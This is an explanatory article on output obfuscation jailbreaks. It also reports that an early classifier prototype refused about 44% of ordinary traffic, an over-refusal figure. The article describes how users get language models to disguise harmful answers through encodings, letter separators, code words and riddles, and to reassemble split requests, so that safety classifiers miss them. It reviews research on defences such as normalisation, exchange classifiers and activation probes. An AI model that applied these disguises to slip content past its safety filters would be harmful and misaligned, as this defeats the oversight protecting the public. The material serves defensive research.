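# Output obfuscation attacks: jailbreaks that disguise a model's answer from the filter reading it

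## What output obfuscation is and how it was identified

An output obfuscation attack gets a harmful answer from a language model past a filter that checks the answer. The user asks for something the model should refuse to provide and tells it to disguise the answer by writing it in code, breaking it into odd pieces or using innocent-sounding words. The filter detects nothing harmful in the disguised text and lets it through. The user, who chose the disguise, then turns the text back into plain language. The attack is a kind of jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Much of the public information about these attacks comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and concerns filters meant to stop a model from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

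### The guarded model

Developers protect a language model in layers. They train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and they can add two filters outside it, one that blocks prompts before the model answers them and one that blocks answers on their way to the user. Either filter may be a plain list of forbidden strings or a classifier, which is a second model trained to judge whether a text is harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the system in which output obfuscation was later identified as a weakness. They added an input classifier to judge the prompts sent to a Claude model and an output-only classifier to judge its answers. The output-only classifier doesn't see the prompt and can stop an answer partway through.

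The filter on the answer matters because a harmful request can be worded in many ways. A user can present it as fiction, spread it over several turns, or bury it in a long document. The answer varies less, because if the model gives the forbidden instructions, they appear in its text, where a filter can find them however the user obtained them. An output classifier therefore works against many universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that each draw detailed answers to most or all harmful questions in a domain.

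Sharma and colleagues estimated how much each layer of defense helped, using a random sample of prompts from people they had invited to attack the system. About 16% of the attacks succeeded against a model with no safety training, and 14% against one with it. An input classifier reduced this to 2%. Adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%, stopping about three in four of the attacks that the other layers had missed. The starting figure is low, probably because many attackers reworded their questions so much that the answers no longer met the original request. The prototype also refused roughly 44% of ordinary traffic.

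All of this assumes that a harmful answer looks like one. Output obfuscation attacks that assumption.

### Three forms of disguise

Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer has forbidden its model to explain how to bake bread. The filter should then stop the answer "Knead the dough, leave it for an hour, then put it in the oven."

The simplest disguise changes the characters but keeps every word of the answer in its original order. The user asks for a separator between letters, so that "dough" becomes "d-o-u-g-h", or for a standard encoding such as Base64, which represents arbitrary data as ordinary letters and digits. In Base64, "dough" becomes "ZG91Z2g=".

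A user can instead have the model replace the key words. The prompt tells the model to call dough "luggage", kneading "packing" and the oven "the station". The model then writes, "Pack the luggage, leave it for an hour, then take it to the station." The result is ordinary English about travel. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got models to replace the names of sensitive chemicals in this way.

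The model can also reword the whole answer as a metaphor or riddle: "Wake the sleeping grain with warm hands, give it an hour to dream, and send it to the fire." The reader has to interpret the answer because there is no table of replacements to look up. Cunningham and colleagues also found attackers using this form.

Some years earlier, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study of why safety training fails, sorted disguised requests in a similar way, into schemes that work on characters, on words and on the whole prompt. For a defender, though, the location of the key to the disguise matters more.

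Base64 is a public encoding, so anyone who has the encoded answer can decode it without seeing the conversation, and in principle a classifier can too. The same is true of an answer with separators between its letters. The key to the luggage sentence, however, is in the prompt, so a reader who has only the answer can't tell it from an ordinary sentence about travel. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that some disguised answers are impossible to interpret without the prompt, while many others, such as those in Base64, don't require that context.

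The three forms do not divide neatly by whether the key is private. A user can scramble the alphabet at random and put the table in the prompt, which changes only characters but still makes the key private. Even then, a codebreaker might recover the key from a long enough text, and the text would at least look strange. Some riddles depend on private knowledge and others don't, and many people would guess the one about bread.

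To score a jailbreak, Sharma and colleagues had to know what a disguised answer said, so they had a language model decode it in two steps. In the first, the model received the user's prompt and wrote instructions for undoing whatever disguise the prompt was likely to produce. In the second, it received those instructions and the answer, but not the prompt. The instructions therefore had to include any table of replacements, especially a randomised one, because the model had no other access to it in the second step. An output-only classifier has to decode the answer without such instructions. Cunningham and colleagues address this with the exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it.

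### Reconstruction attacks, which hide the request

A user who wants a disguised answer has to ask for the disguise in the prompt, where an input classifier can catch the instruction. Sharma and colleagues used this to help protect their output classifier. They trained their input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up coded communication or asked for an answer nobody could understand without seeing the prompt. An attacker therefore has to get the request, the instruction to disguise the answer, or both past the input classifier.

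A reconstruction attack splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces that the model then reassembles. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with program code in which several small functions each return a fragment of a sentence, with an unrelated function among them. The user asks the model to join the fragments and respond to the result. In the bread example, one function might return "how do I", another "bake", and another "a loaf". The question appears as a full sentence only once the model has put it together.

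Output obfuscation is related to an older technique called payload splitting. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) describes payload splitting as breaking harmful content into benign components, which the target model then recombines. Wei and colleagues use the term for splitting sensitive words into smaller strings, and credit it to Kang, Li and colleagues' *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (2023).

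Reconstruction and output obfuscation work well together because each hides text that the other leaves readable. If an attacker only scatters the request, the model reassembles it and replies in plain language, which the output classifier can catch. Disguising only the answer leaves a plain request for the input classifier to catch. When the attacker does both, the input classifier receives what looks like a file of code and passes it. The model then joins the fragments and answers the question with a separator between every two letters. If the output-only classifier has not learned to read such strings, it passes the answer too.

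Cunningham and colleagues' code example combines the two in this way. A reader could undo its disguise from the answer alone, so a better output-only classifier might have caught it. Such a classifier would not be enough if the attacker paired a scattered request with an agreed code word.

### From ciphered chats to a named class

Early work on disguised conversations focused on safety training and considered filters only briefly. In July 2023, Wei and colleagues tried about thirty jailbreaks on GPT-4 and an early Claude model, using 32 harmful prompts. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the prompts when they encoded the request in Base64 and also asked for the answer in Base64. It complied with 9% when only the request was encoded, 6% (two prompts) when only the answer was, and 3% when neither was. Disguising only the answer did little against safety training, as one would expect, since the model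 could still see the harmful request in plain text. It is useful against filters because, as Wei and colleagues pointed out, a filtering model that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a Base64 answer. They expected such gaps to widen as models grew more capable.

A month later, *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) presented a method for holding conversations in cipher. The user sent an enciphered message, the model replied in the same cipher, and a small program decoded the reply. On English questions about crime, a simple letter-substitution cipher made 73.4% of GPT-4's responses unsafe. When the researchers showed the model similar examples of unsafe answers without a cipher, the figure was 1.0%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer because it couldn't reply sensibly in the cipher. In a check of 50 responses, it never produced a sensible reply, while GPT-4 did so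 94% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues also tested a variant called SelfCipher, in which they told GPT-4 that it was an expert in a secret code but kept the questions and answers in plain English. GPT-4 produced unsafe responses 70.9% of the time, almost as often as with the real cipher. The role-play and the examples may therefore explain much of the effect that the paper's title attributes to GPT-4's cleverness with ciphers. Any output classifier could have read SelfCipher's replies directly, whereas it would have had to decode the enciphered ones or block them as suspicious. Yuan and colleagues did not test the methods against an output filter, because their target was the model's own training.

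By January 2025, Anthropic's researchers were treating disguised answers as a threat to filters in particular. Sharma and colleagues refer to the idea as "coded communication" when describing the input classifier and as "obfuscated outputs" in an appendix on the classifiers' instructions. In another appendix, on grading, they allow for jailbreaks that request Base64 to get past the output classifier. The people they paid to attack the prototype had tried encoding schemes and breaking harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts. None of the 113 reports these attackers submitted answered all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

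Anthropic then ran a harder, public test. From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the new classifiers, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an announcement later updated with the results, 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody cleared every level in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because it required supplying parts of an answer and some reworking between questions. The other two did not meet the contest's criteria.

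Two of the most successful strategies Anthropic listed are forms of output obfuscation, though it did not use that term. Attackers used ciphers and encodings to evade the output classifier, and they replaced harmful keywords with innocuous ones. The list also included role-play and prompt injection (planting instructions that trick the model). Anthropic did not give a success rate for each strategy or say which ones the four winners had used, so the demo is good evidence that disguises worked against these classifiers but reveals little about how much they contributed. The conditions also favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader gave them immediate feedback on whether an answer counted, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal service it could have patched them.

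That announcement uses neither "output obfuscation attack" nor "reconstruction attack". Its closest wording is a remark that the grader would have passed a few more submissions with extra "output-deobfuscation steps". The term "output obfuscation attack" was in use by September 2025, when Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described tests by the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British AI Security Institute, two government bodies. The report lists "input and output obfuscation attacks" among the testers' discoveries. However, its example is splitting harmful strings into seemingly benign components within a wider context, which is closer to what was later called reconstruction. The report also mentions a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful interactions to escape detection. Anthropic restructured its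 safeguards in response, because it judged that patching the single exploit would leave the underlying weakness in place.

Cunningham and colleagues separated the two ideas in January 2026, after further attacks on the earlier type of system, which had an input classifier and an output-only classifier. They described reconstruction as an attack on the first and output obfuscation as an attack on the second. They defined output obfuscation broadly, as any disguise of the answer that gets past an output-only classifier, whether or not the prompt is needed to undo it. Anthropic's companion post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, defines it more narrowly, as disguises that appear harmless to a classifier looking only at the output. The luggage sentence fits both definitions. Base64 text fits the second badly, since it looks unreadable rather than harmless, and a filter can be set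 to block unreadable text.

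## Why exact-match filters fail, and the limit on any filter that sees only the output

An exact-match filter blocks any output that contains a listed string, such as a word or phrase. It is the simplest kind of output filter and the easiest to get past. Suppose a developer lists "saffron" to stop a model from mentioning it. The filter blocks "Add the saffron to the rice" but passes "Add the s-a-f-f-r-o-n to the rice", because the hyphens break up the listed string.

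The developer could add the hyphenated spelling to the list, but there are too many others. "Saffron" has six gaps between its letters. If a user can leave each gap empty or fill it with one of ten symbols, each gap has 11 possibilities and the word has 11^6 = 1,771,561 spellings. With up to two symbols per gap, there are 111^6 spellings, or nearly two trillion.

### What normalising the text can undo

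The usual remedy is to normalise the answer, or convert it to a standard form, before comparing it with the list. A filter might make every letter lower-case and delete all punctuation and spaces. All 1,771,561 spellings then become "saffron", so a single entry catches them.

Deleting spaces also creates false matches by joining neighboring words. If "cat" is on the list, "magic attic" becomes "magicattic" and matches. Short words cause most of these false matches, but longer words can too. For example, "this affront" becomes "thisaffront", which contains "saffron".

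Stripping punctuation does not help a filter catch "norffas", which is "saffron" backwards. The developer can add steps that read the answer in reverse, decode Base64, and so on, but a user can stack disguises, for instance by reversing a text and then encoding it. A filter with ten such steps that tries every chain of up to three must check 1,110 versions of each answer, and every version adds another chance of a false match. The filter will still miss any encoding the developer did not think of.

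Some disguises leave no string to recover. "The dried red threads of a crocus" describes saffron without spelling the word in any form. The developer could list that phrase, but there are many other ways to describe the spice. A code word set in the prompt, such as "velvet" for "saffron", is just as hard to list in advance.

Normalising an answer can undo a disguise if the developer has anticipated its rule and that rule can be reversed from the answer alone. This can work for separators, odd capitals, reversed text and standard encodings, but not for descriptions, code words or alphabets scrambled according to a table in the prompt.

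### Tests on passages, passwords and keys

In most published tests, the filter had the easy task of protecting a specific text that the developer already had. The earliest tests used models that are now outdated, but the same weaknesses have appeared since.

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter to stop models from reciting their training data. Whenever the next token (a word or piece of a word) would have completed a ten-token sequence on a list drawn from the training data, the filter made the model choose a different token. The filter caught every listed sequence, and the models' output became less like the original. But when the filter blocked a model's first choice, the model sometimes misspelled a word or wrote "&" for "and" and then continued reciting, even though nobody had asked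 it to disguise the text.

The same researchers tested GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, which had a filter to block suggestions that matched roughly 150 characters of public code. Copilot would not complete a well-known function from the game Quake when they prompted it with the original code, but it did when they gave the variables French names. In other cases, Copilot changed capitals or spacing without being prompted to, and its output passed the filter.

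A year later, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tried to make models reveal their system prompts, the hidden instructions a company places before the user's message. Their filter returned an empty answer whenever the output shared five consecutive words with the secret prompt. This cut the success rate of their ordinary attacks to 0% on all three models they tested, including GPT-4.

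They then told three other models to put a symbol between words or to use a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. They counted an attack as successful if it recovered at least 90% of the prompt. Averaged over three sets of prompts, the new attacks succeeded about 0% of the time on Alpaca-7B, 35% on Vicuna-33B and 72% on Llama-2-chat-70B. Without a filter, the original attacks had succeeded 68%, 94% and 95% of the time. The smallest model was safe mainly because it could not follow the instructions. The models differed in training as well as size, so the comparison is only weak evidence that larger models are harder to filter. None of the three could apply the cipher properly, and most of the successes came from putting symbols between words, which a filter could have countered by stripping punctuation.

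It would not have dealt with translation. *PSM* (2025), a paper on protecting system prompts, retested the five-word filter. On one set of prompts, the filter cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 20–42% to 1–9%. When the attacks also asked for the answer in another language, the rate fell only from 15–37% to 10–29%.

People who can study a filter and try again do better than a fixed list of attacks. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando et al., 2024) describes a contest in which teams protected a six-character secret with instructions to the model and filters on its answers, and other teams tried to extract it. Attackers broke each of the 44 accepted defenses at least once. The best defenders had prepared for changed capitals, letter-by-letter spelling and common encodings, so one winning attack team had the model use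 an ordinary word to stand for each character. Some teams used the defense to check their guesses, because the model's response could change when it contained the real secret.

Still, only 4% of the 137,063 chats extracted a secret, so the defenses stopped most attempts. The contest can't show how much the filters contributed, because many teams also planted fake secrets and told the model not to reveal the real one.

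The password game Gandalf better shows what a simple filter adds to other defenses. For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players trying to get a password out of a model. One level checked messages for forbidden strings, and in the researchers' example a player beats it by asking for the password backwards. Another level used a language model as a checker, and a third used a longer set of instructions. When the researchers ran the last prompt of each session against all three defenses, only 14.5% of the attacks failed against every one. Some failed against just one, so each defense contributed something. Everyone who reached the final level had already beaten the three defenses separately, yet only 2.9% to 6.4% of them, depending on the version of the game, beat all three together. Pfister and colleagues warn against using their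 data to rank the defenses, because they had put more work into some than others.

In the clearest test of normalising, Rahman and Kim (2026, *The Framing Gap*) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a made-up secret and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained instructions to send the secret, either plainly or in disguise, to an outside address. One filter looked for the exact secret in outgoing messages. Another removed separators and undid several encodings before looking for it. The table shows how often the secret got out in 20 trials of each kind.

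| Form of the secret | No filter | Exact match | Normalised match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Spaces between characters | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Hyphens between characters | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ROT13 (letters moved 13 places) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Exact matching stopped every plain leak and none of the disguised ones. Normalising stopped all the disguises that Rahman and Kim had written it to undo, but failed completely on ROT13, which they had deliberately left out. Undoing ROT13 takes a line of code, so the failure mainly shows what happens when the developer leaves a disguise out. Two other encodings they left out produced no leaks even without a filter.

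Rahman and Kim prefer a defense that ignores the content and allows messages only to approved addresses. This works when the attacker is at an unapproved address, but it doesn't help against output obfuscation, where the attacker is the person receiving the answer.

### What exact matching is good for

Exact matching remains useful when nobody is trying to get round it. A model may recite a memorised passage or include a password in a reply by mistake, and it often copies the text exactly, so the filter can catch it. The filter needs no training and always gives the same result for the same text. When it blocks something, the developer can find the entry responsible and remove that entry if the block was a mistake.

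Exact-match filtering also takes little computation and storage. Amer, Kinczel and Long note in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) that a program can enforce a finite list of banned phrases perfectly, in a number of steps equal to the length of the answer. Ippolito and colleagues' filter took up 1.6 gigabytes for 800 gigabytes of training text, storing only runs of text that occurred more than once. Ippolito and colleagues call such defenses "necessary but not sufficient", which seems fair given that Copilot sometimes evaded its filter by accident.

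In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) compared ways of detecting leaked credentials in a small open model's output. Exact matching was the worst of the four text-based methods at telling leaks from harmless cases. It would rank a random leak above a random harmless case 73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Looser text matching scored 80%, a trained safety classifier 85%, and comparing meanings 90%. But exact matching had the fewest false alarms, at 8% against 9% to 18% for the others. Chauhan and Revankar kept a text check in their own system as a "deterministic backstop" behind other monitors.

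Exact-match filters work best for things like passwords, which have one correct form and rarely appear by chance. Dangerous instructions have no fixed wording, so an exact-match filter would miss many of them even if the user didn't ask the model to disguise them.

### An answer that could mean anything

A better filter would judge what the answer means. But sometimes the answer doesn't contain enough information for that, however good the filter is.

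Suppose a user lists eight cities in a prompt, picks one at random and tells the model to call it "the blue cup". Whichever city the user picked, the model answers, "The meeting is in the blue cup." The developer's rule forbids naming Lisbon but allows the other seven. If the filter always blocks this sentence, it is wrong seven times out of eight, and if it always passes it, it misses Lisbon every time. If it blocks at random 30% of the time, it catches 30% of the Lisbon answers and stops 30% of the harmless ones. Training the filter cannot improve on this, because it receives the same text in all eight cases.

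A filter could flag the output as a possible code because a cup is an odd place for a meeting, but it couldn't work out the city from that. The user could also avoid the flag by choosing a phrase that sounds like the name of a café.

Real codes often reveal more. Suppose the model writes, "Steep a pinch of velvet in warm stock until it turns golden, then pour it over the rice." Many cooks would guess that "velvet" means saffron, because the rest of the recipe is in plain language. To hide the meaning completely, the user has to replace everything that hints at it. The more of the answer the code replaces, the harder it is to keep the text sounding natural.

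### The general argument and its assumptions

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this problem as a theorem about a filter that sorts all possible answers, up to some maximum length, into permitted and forbidden ones by their meaning. If the filter forbids an answer, it must also forbid every encoded version that the user knows how to decode. The theorem assumes that the model can apply any reversible encoding the user specifies. Under these conditions, a filter that doesn't know which encodings the user can undo must either permit everything or forbid everything.

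Suppose a filter permits "The meeting is in the blue cup" and forbids "The meeting is in Lisbon". The user may have told the model to use a reversible encoding that swaps those two sentences. The permitted sentence would then be the forbidden one in disguise, and by its own rule the filter should have forbidden it. The same argument applies to every permitted sentence, so a filter that forbids any sentence must forbid them all.

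This means no filter can block every disguised answer and still let the model talk, though filters may still catch many attacks. Most people who receive a sentence about a blue cup have no code in mind, so a developer can reasonably let it pass. Amer and colleagues prove a related theorem about the limits of filters, and they stress that it sets no minimum for the average error in ordinary use. They also point out that a low average error offers little reassurance when an attacker chooses the outputs.

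No model fully meets these assumptions, since none can apply every possible encoding, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2023 could not manage a Caesar cipher. By contrast, when Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o to encode their short secret, it was right every time with five of six methods and never with the sixth, base32. A short secret is much easier to encode than several pages of instructions, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o could reliably disguise a long answer. Glukhov and colleagues expected tools to overcome these limitations, since a model that can run code can have a program do the encoding. But the model may have to put the plain text into the program first, where a filter could check it.

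An attacker needs only one encoding that the model can apply and the filter can't undo. Replacing a few words according to a list in the prompt is much easier for a model than applying a cipher, and the user, who wrote the list, can always decode the result.

The theorem would not apply if a developer allowed only a small set of approved answers, but Glukhov and colleagues find that this would make the model much less useful. Even two approved answers could leak information if the user asked enough questions. The user could have the model encode a forbidden word as ones and zeros, then ask for one digit at a time, with "yes" standing for one and "no" for zero. At eight digits per letter, "saffron" would take 56 questions. The model would have to track the digits correctly throughout, and a filter on the prompts might well block the questions.

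Glukhov and colleagues' result about outputs doesn't apply to filters that also read the prompt, as exchange classifiers do. If the prompt defines "the blue cup", such a filter can use that definition to interpret the answer. Glukhov and colleagues describe one way around this in theory, where the user and the model agree on a secret key through a standard cryptographic exchange. Someone who read every message still couldn't work out the key. But the model would have to do the arithmetic correctly and keep its own secret number out of any text the filter can read.

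## Trained classifiers, and judging the answer together with the prompt

A trained classifier learns from many examples labelled harmful or harmless, then scores new text, so it can recognise harmful text that nobody has put on a list. It is much harder to get past than an exact-match filter, but an output-only classifier judges the answer without the prompt. Sharma and colleagues relied on their input classifier to cover this weakness. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt.

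### Training on disguised text

Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, block advice on purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then wrote questions on each topic, with harmful and harmless answers.

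Next, the researchers varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreaking techniques, sometimes several at once. Each variant kept its original label, so if bread recipes are forbidden, a bread recipe in French or Base64 is too. A classifier trained on enough variants can learn to recognise the recipe in each of them, and the developer doesn't have to write a decoding rule for every disguise. This works when a reader could undo the disguise from the answer alone. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers generally became more robust as they added more kinds of variation.

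Sharma and colleagues also tested the system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. It blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model's safety training alone. This is weaker evidence about disguised answers than it seems, because the new techniques may have produced answers like those the output classifier was trained on. The researchers also suspected that the unfamiliar techniques made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

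A classifier trained on disguised text can learn to treat the disguise itself as the sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on two small, openly released input classifiers from Astroware AI, describes an early design trained on translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The developers then disguised harmful and harmless prompts in the same ways, including role-play, Base64 and translation into 46 languages, so that the classifiers could tell them apart only by the request itself.

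The fix worked only in part. In the developers' multilingual test, the smaller classifier wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts and 22.5% of those in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so an unfamiliar script no longer seemed to matter much for those three languages. But it wrongly flagged 68.5% in a group of South Asian languages and 62.7% in a Southeast Asian group. The report attributes this to a shortage of harmful examples in those languages, though its figures show that harmful examples made up a smaller share of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data.

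Sharma and colleagues also varied both harmful and harmless examples, but they made one exception to the principle that a disguise is not evidence of harm. Their input classifier's rule against coded communication applied regardless of the code's purpose. That seems reasonable in a domain like chemical weapons, where few honest users need an answer that nobody else can understand. HaloGuard could be trained to apply the same rule, but it never receives answers, so it could catch only the request for a disguise.

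### Stopping an answer partway

Users of a chat service expect text to appear as the model writes it, so the output-only classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. After each token, it estimates

p(y = 1 | t_1, …, t_T′)

where t_1 to t_T′ are the tokens so far, and y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as this probability passes a threshold. In training, the classifier receives a penalty at every token for the gap between its estimate and the label of the complete answer.

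Harmful answers often begin harmlessly. "Mix the flour with water" could open a forbidden bread recipe or a permitted recipe for paste. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the training data contains equal numbers of both, the penalty pushes the estimate for that sentence towards 50%, even though the sentence is innocent. Sharma and colleagues partly dealt with this by gradually shifting the penalty during training to the highest estimate so far. This matches how the system works in use, where a single high estimate permanently stops the answer.

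A classifier can also stop an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues examined about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. When the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it at the token that first passed the threshold and had a language model judge the remaining text. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, the user would already have received harmful content, in addition to the 3.3% of attempts that the system did not block. The rate among answers that the output classifier stopped must be higher than 1.17%, because the total includes attempts that the input classifier blocked before the model wrote anything.

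Protection also depends on the software around the classifier. During the first bug bounty, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to this error.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

None of this helps when the key to the disguise is in the prompt, as with the luggage sentence. The 2025 design left such cases to the input classifier. But many harmless prompts also define terms, such as those for a board game or a company's products. If the attacker's prompt looks like one of those, or scatters the definition in pieces, the input classifier may pass it. The output classifier then sees only the answer, which looks harmless without the definition.

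An exchange classifier first scores the prompt by itself, as an input classifier would. Then, after each batch of tokens the model generates, it scores the answer so far together with the prompt. In an example from Anthropic, an answer about how to use "food flavorings" looks harmful only when read with a prompt that makes the phrase a code for chemical reagents.

Reconstruction attacks also become easier to catch. The model often reassembles the scattered request at the start of its answer, in a form that resembles the ciphers input classifiers learn to block. Cunningham and colleagues got these results without special training, by giving their ordinary input classifier the answer as well as the prompt.

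The classifier still has to work out the code. It could fail on an obscure riddle even with the prompt in front of it.

### Results against human attackers

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack both designs, with a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table includes two later versions, which also judge the prompt and answer together.

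| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Rate per 1,000 | Compute, relative to the old pair | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output-only pair | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

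Four of the 13 attacks on the old pair got answers to all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to find. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and took 100 hours to find.

Cunningham and colleagues report 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per query for the exchange classifier, though their counts give a ratio of about 2.1. Only 15 vulnerabilities were found in total, two of them in the exchange classifier, which received 24.5% of the queries. If the two systems were equally hard to break, two or fewer of the 15 would have been found in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time by chance.

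The later versions strengthen the case. The three systems that judge the whole exchange had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the old pair had the other 13 of the 21. If the old pair had been just as robust, the chance of it having 13 or more would be less than 5%. That calculation treats every vulnerability as independent, which may not be true if one attacker found several. The later tests also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions. The difference is probably real, but its size is hard to estimate.

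The cause of the improvement is less certain. The old pair judged answers with a small internal model, while the exchange classifier used the larger Claude Haiku 3.5, which is why it cost 50% more to run. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers are more robust, so some of the improvement may come from size. An output-only classifier built from Haiku 3.5 would have allowed a cleaner comparison.

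The old pair of classifiers also guarded a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. If anything, a more capable model should be better at following instructions to disguise its answers, which would put the new system at a disadvantage. A bigger limitation here is that they don't divide the vulnerabilities by type of attack, so readers can't tell from the counts how many disguised answers either system let through.

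### A probe inside the guarded model

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues first put a small exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier scored all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. Many false alarms were acceptable because a flag led to a second check rather than a refusal. No paid attacker found a way to get all eight questions answered at the required level of detail. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this version, but they needed automated tools and much effort.

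The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As the guarded model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total indicates a harmful exchange. Since the guarded model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

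They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token wouldn't trigger it. They also concentrated the penalty on the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. A harmful answer's innocent opening then adds little to the penalty, which avoids the flour-and-water problem.

In the production system, the probe scores all conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their scores:

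z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a logit, a score that is positive when harm is more likely than not. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a negative classifier score. If the probe misses an attack completely, the classifier can't correct the error, because it never receives the exchange.

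Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the plain exchange classifier's rate, they would have found one or two, so the test gives little reason to think the probe made the system harder to break. The saving in compute is much clearer, since the production system uses 3.5% as much as the old pair. Anthropic estimates that this is roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

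The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic in the background. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in 2025. But the drop is only about a third when measured against the version of the original pair that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for their comparison, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

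A probe might be especially useful against disguised answers. To describe kneading dough as packing luggage, the guarded model has to keep track of the real recipe, so its activations may represent the dough even though the text never mentions it. A separate classifier has to work out the code, and may fail if it is smaller than the guarded model. Anthropic makes a related argument, that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output.

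Nobody has measured this effect on disguised answers. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, a probe did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The two tended to make different mistakes, and they did better together than either did alone. These results fit the argument, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report results for coded answers separately. The probe might also miss coded answers, because in those experiments it was trained on labels from another classifier. If that classifier had missed a code, the probe would have learned to treat the exchange as harmless.

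### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Glukhov and colleagues' theorem about outputs does not cover a filter that reads the prompt. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves two results that go further.

The first result concerns prompt filters that are much faster than the model. It relies on a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a long computation. In the version Ball and colleagues use, the solver must repeatedly square a number, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. Nobody knows how to speed this up by splitting the work among many computers. But n is the product of two primes, and the puzzle's maker knows them and can use them to take a shortcut.

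An attacker could lock a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hide the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough time could solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a much faster filter could not tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

The second result covers filters that receive the prompt and the answer together, as exchange classifiers do. It holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Here the puzzle is in the answer, and solving it would take too long for any efficient filter.

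Both results assume that the puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and both involve models built specially for the purpose. Ball and colleagues accept that their models may look contrived, but note that attacks on cryptographic systems have often started out that way. The second result also doesn't fit output obfuscation well, because the user must be able to read the answer. A puzzle that takes too long for any efficient filter to solve would also take too long for a user who didn't have the shortcut.

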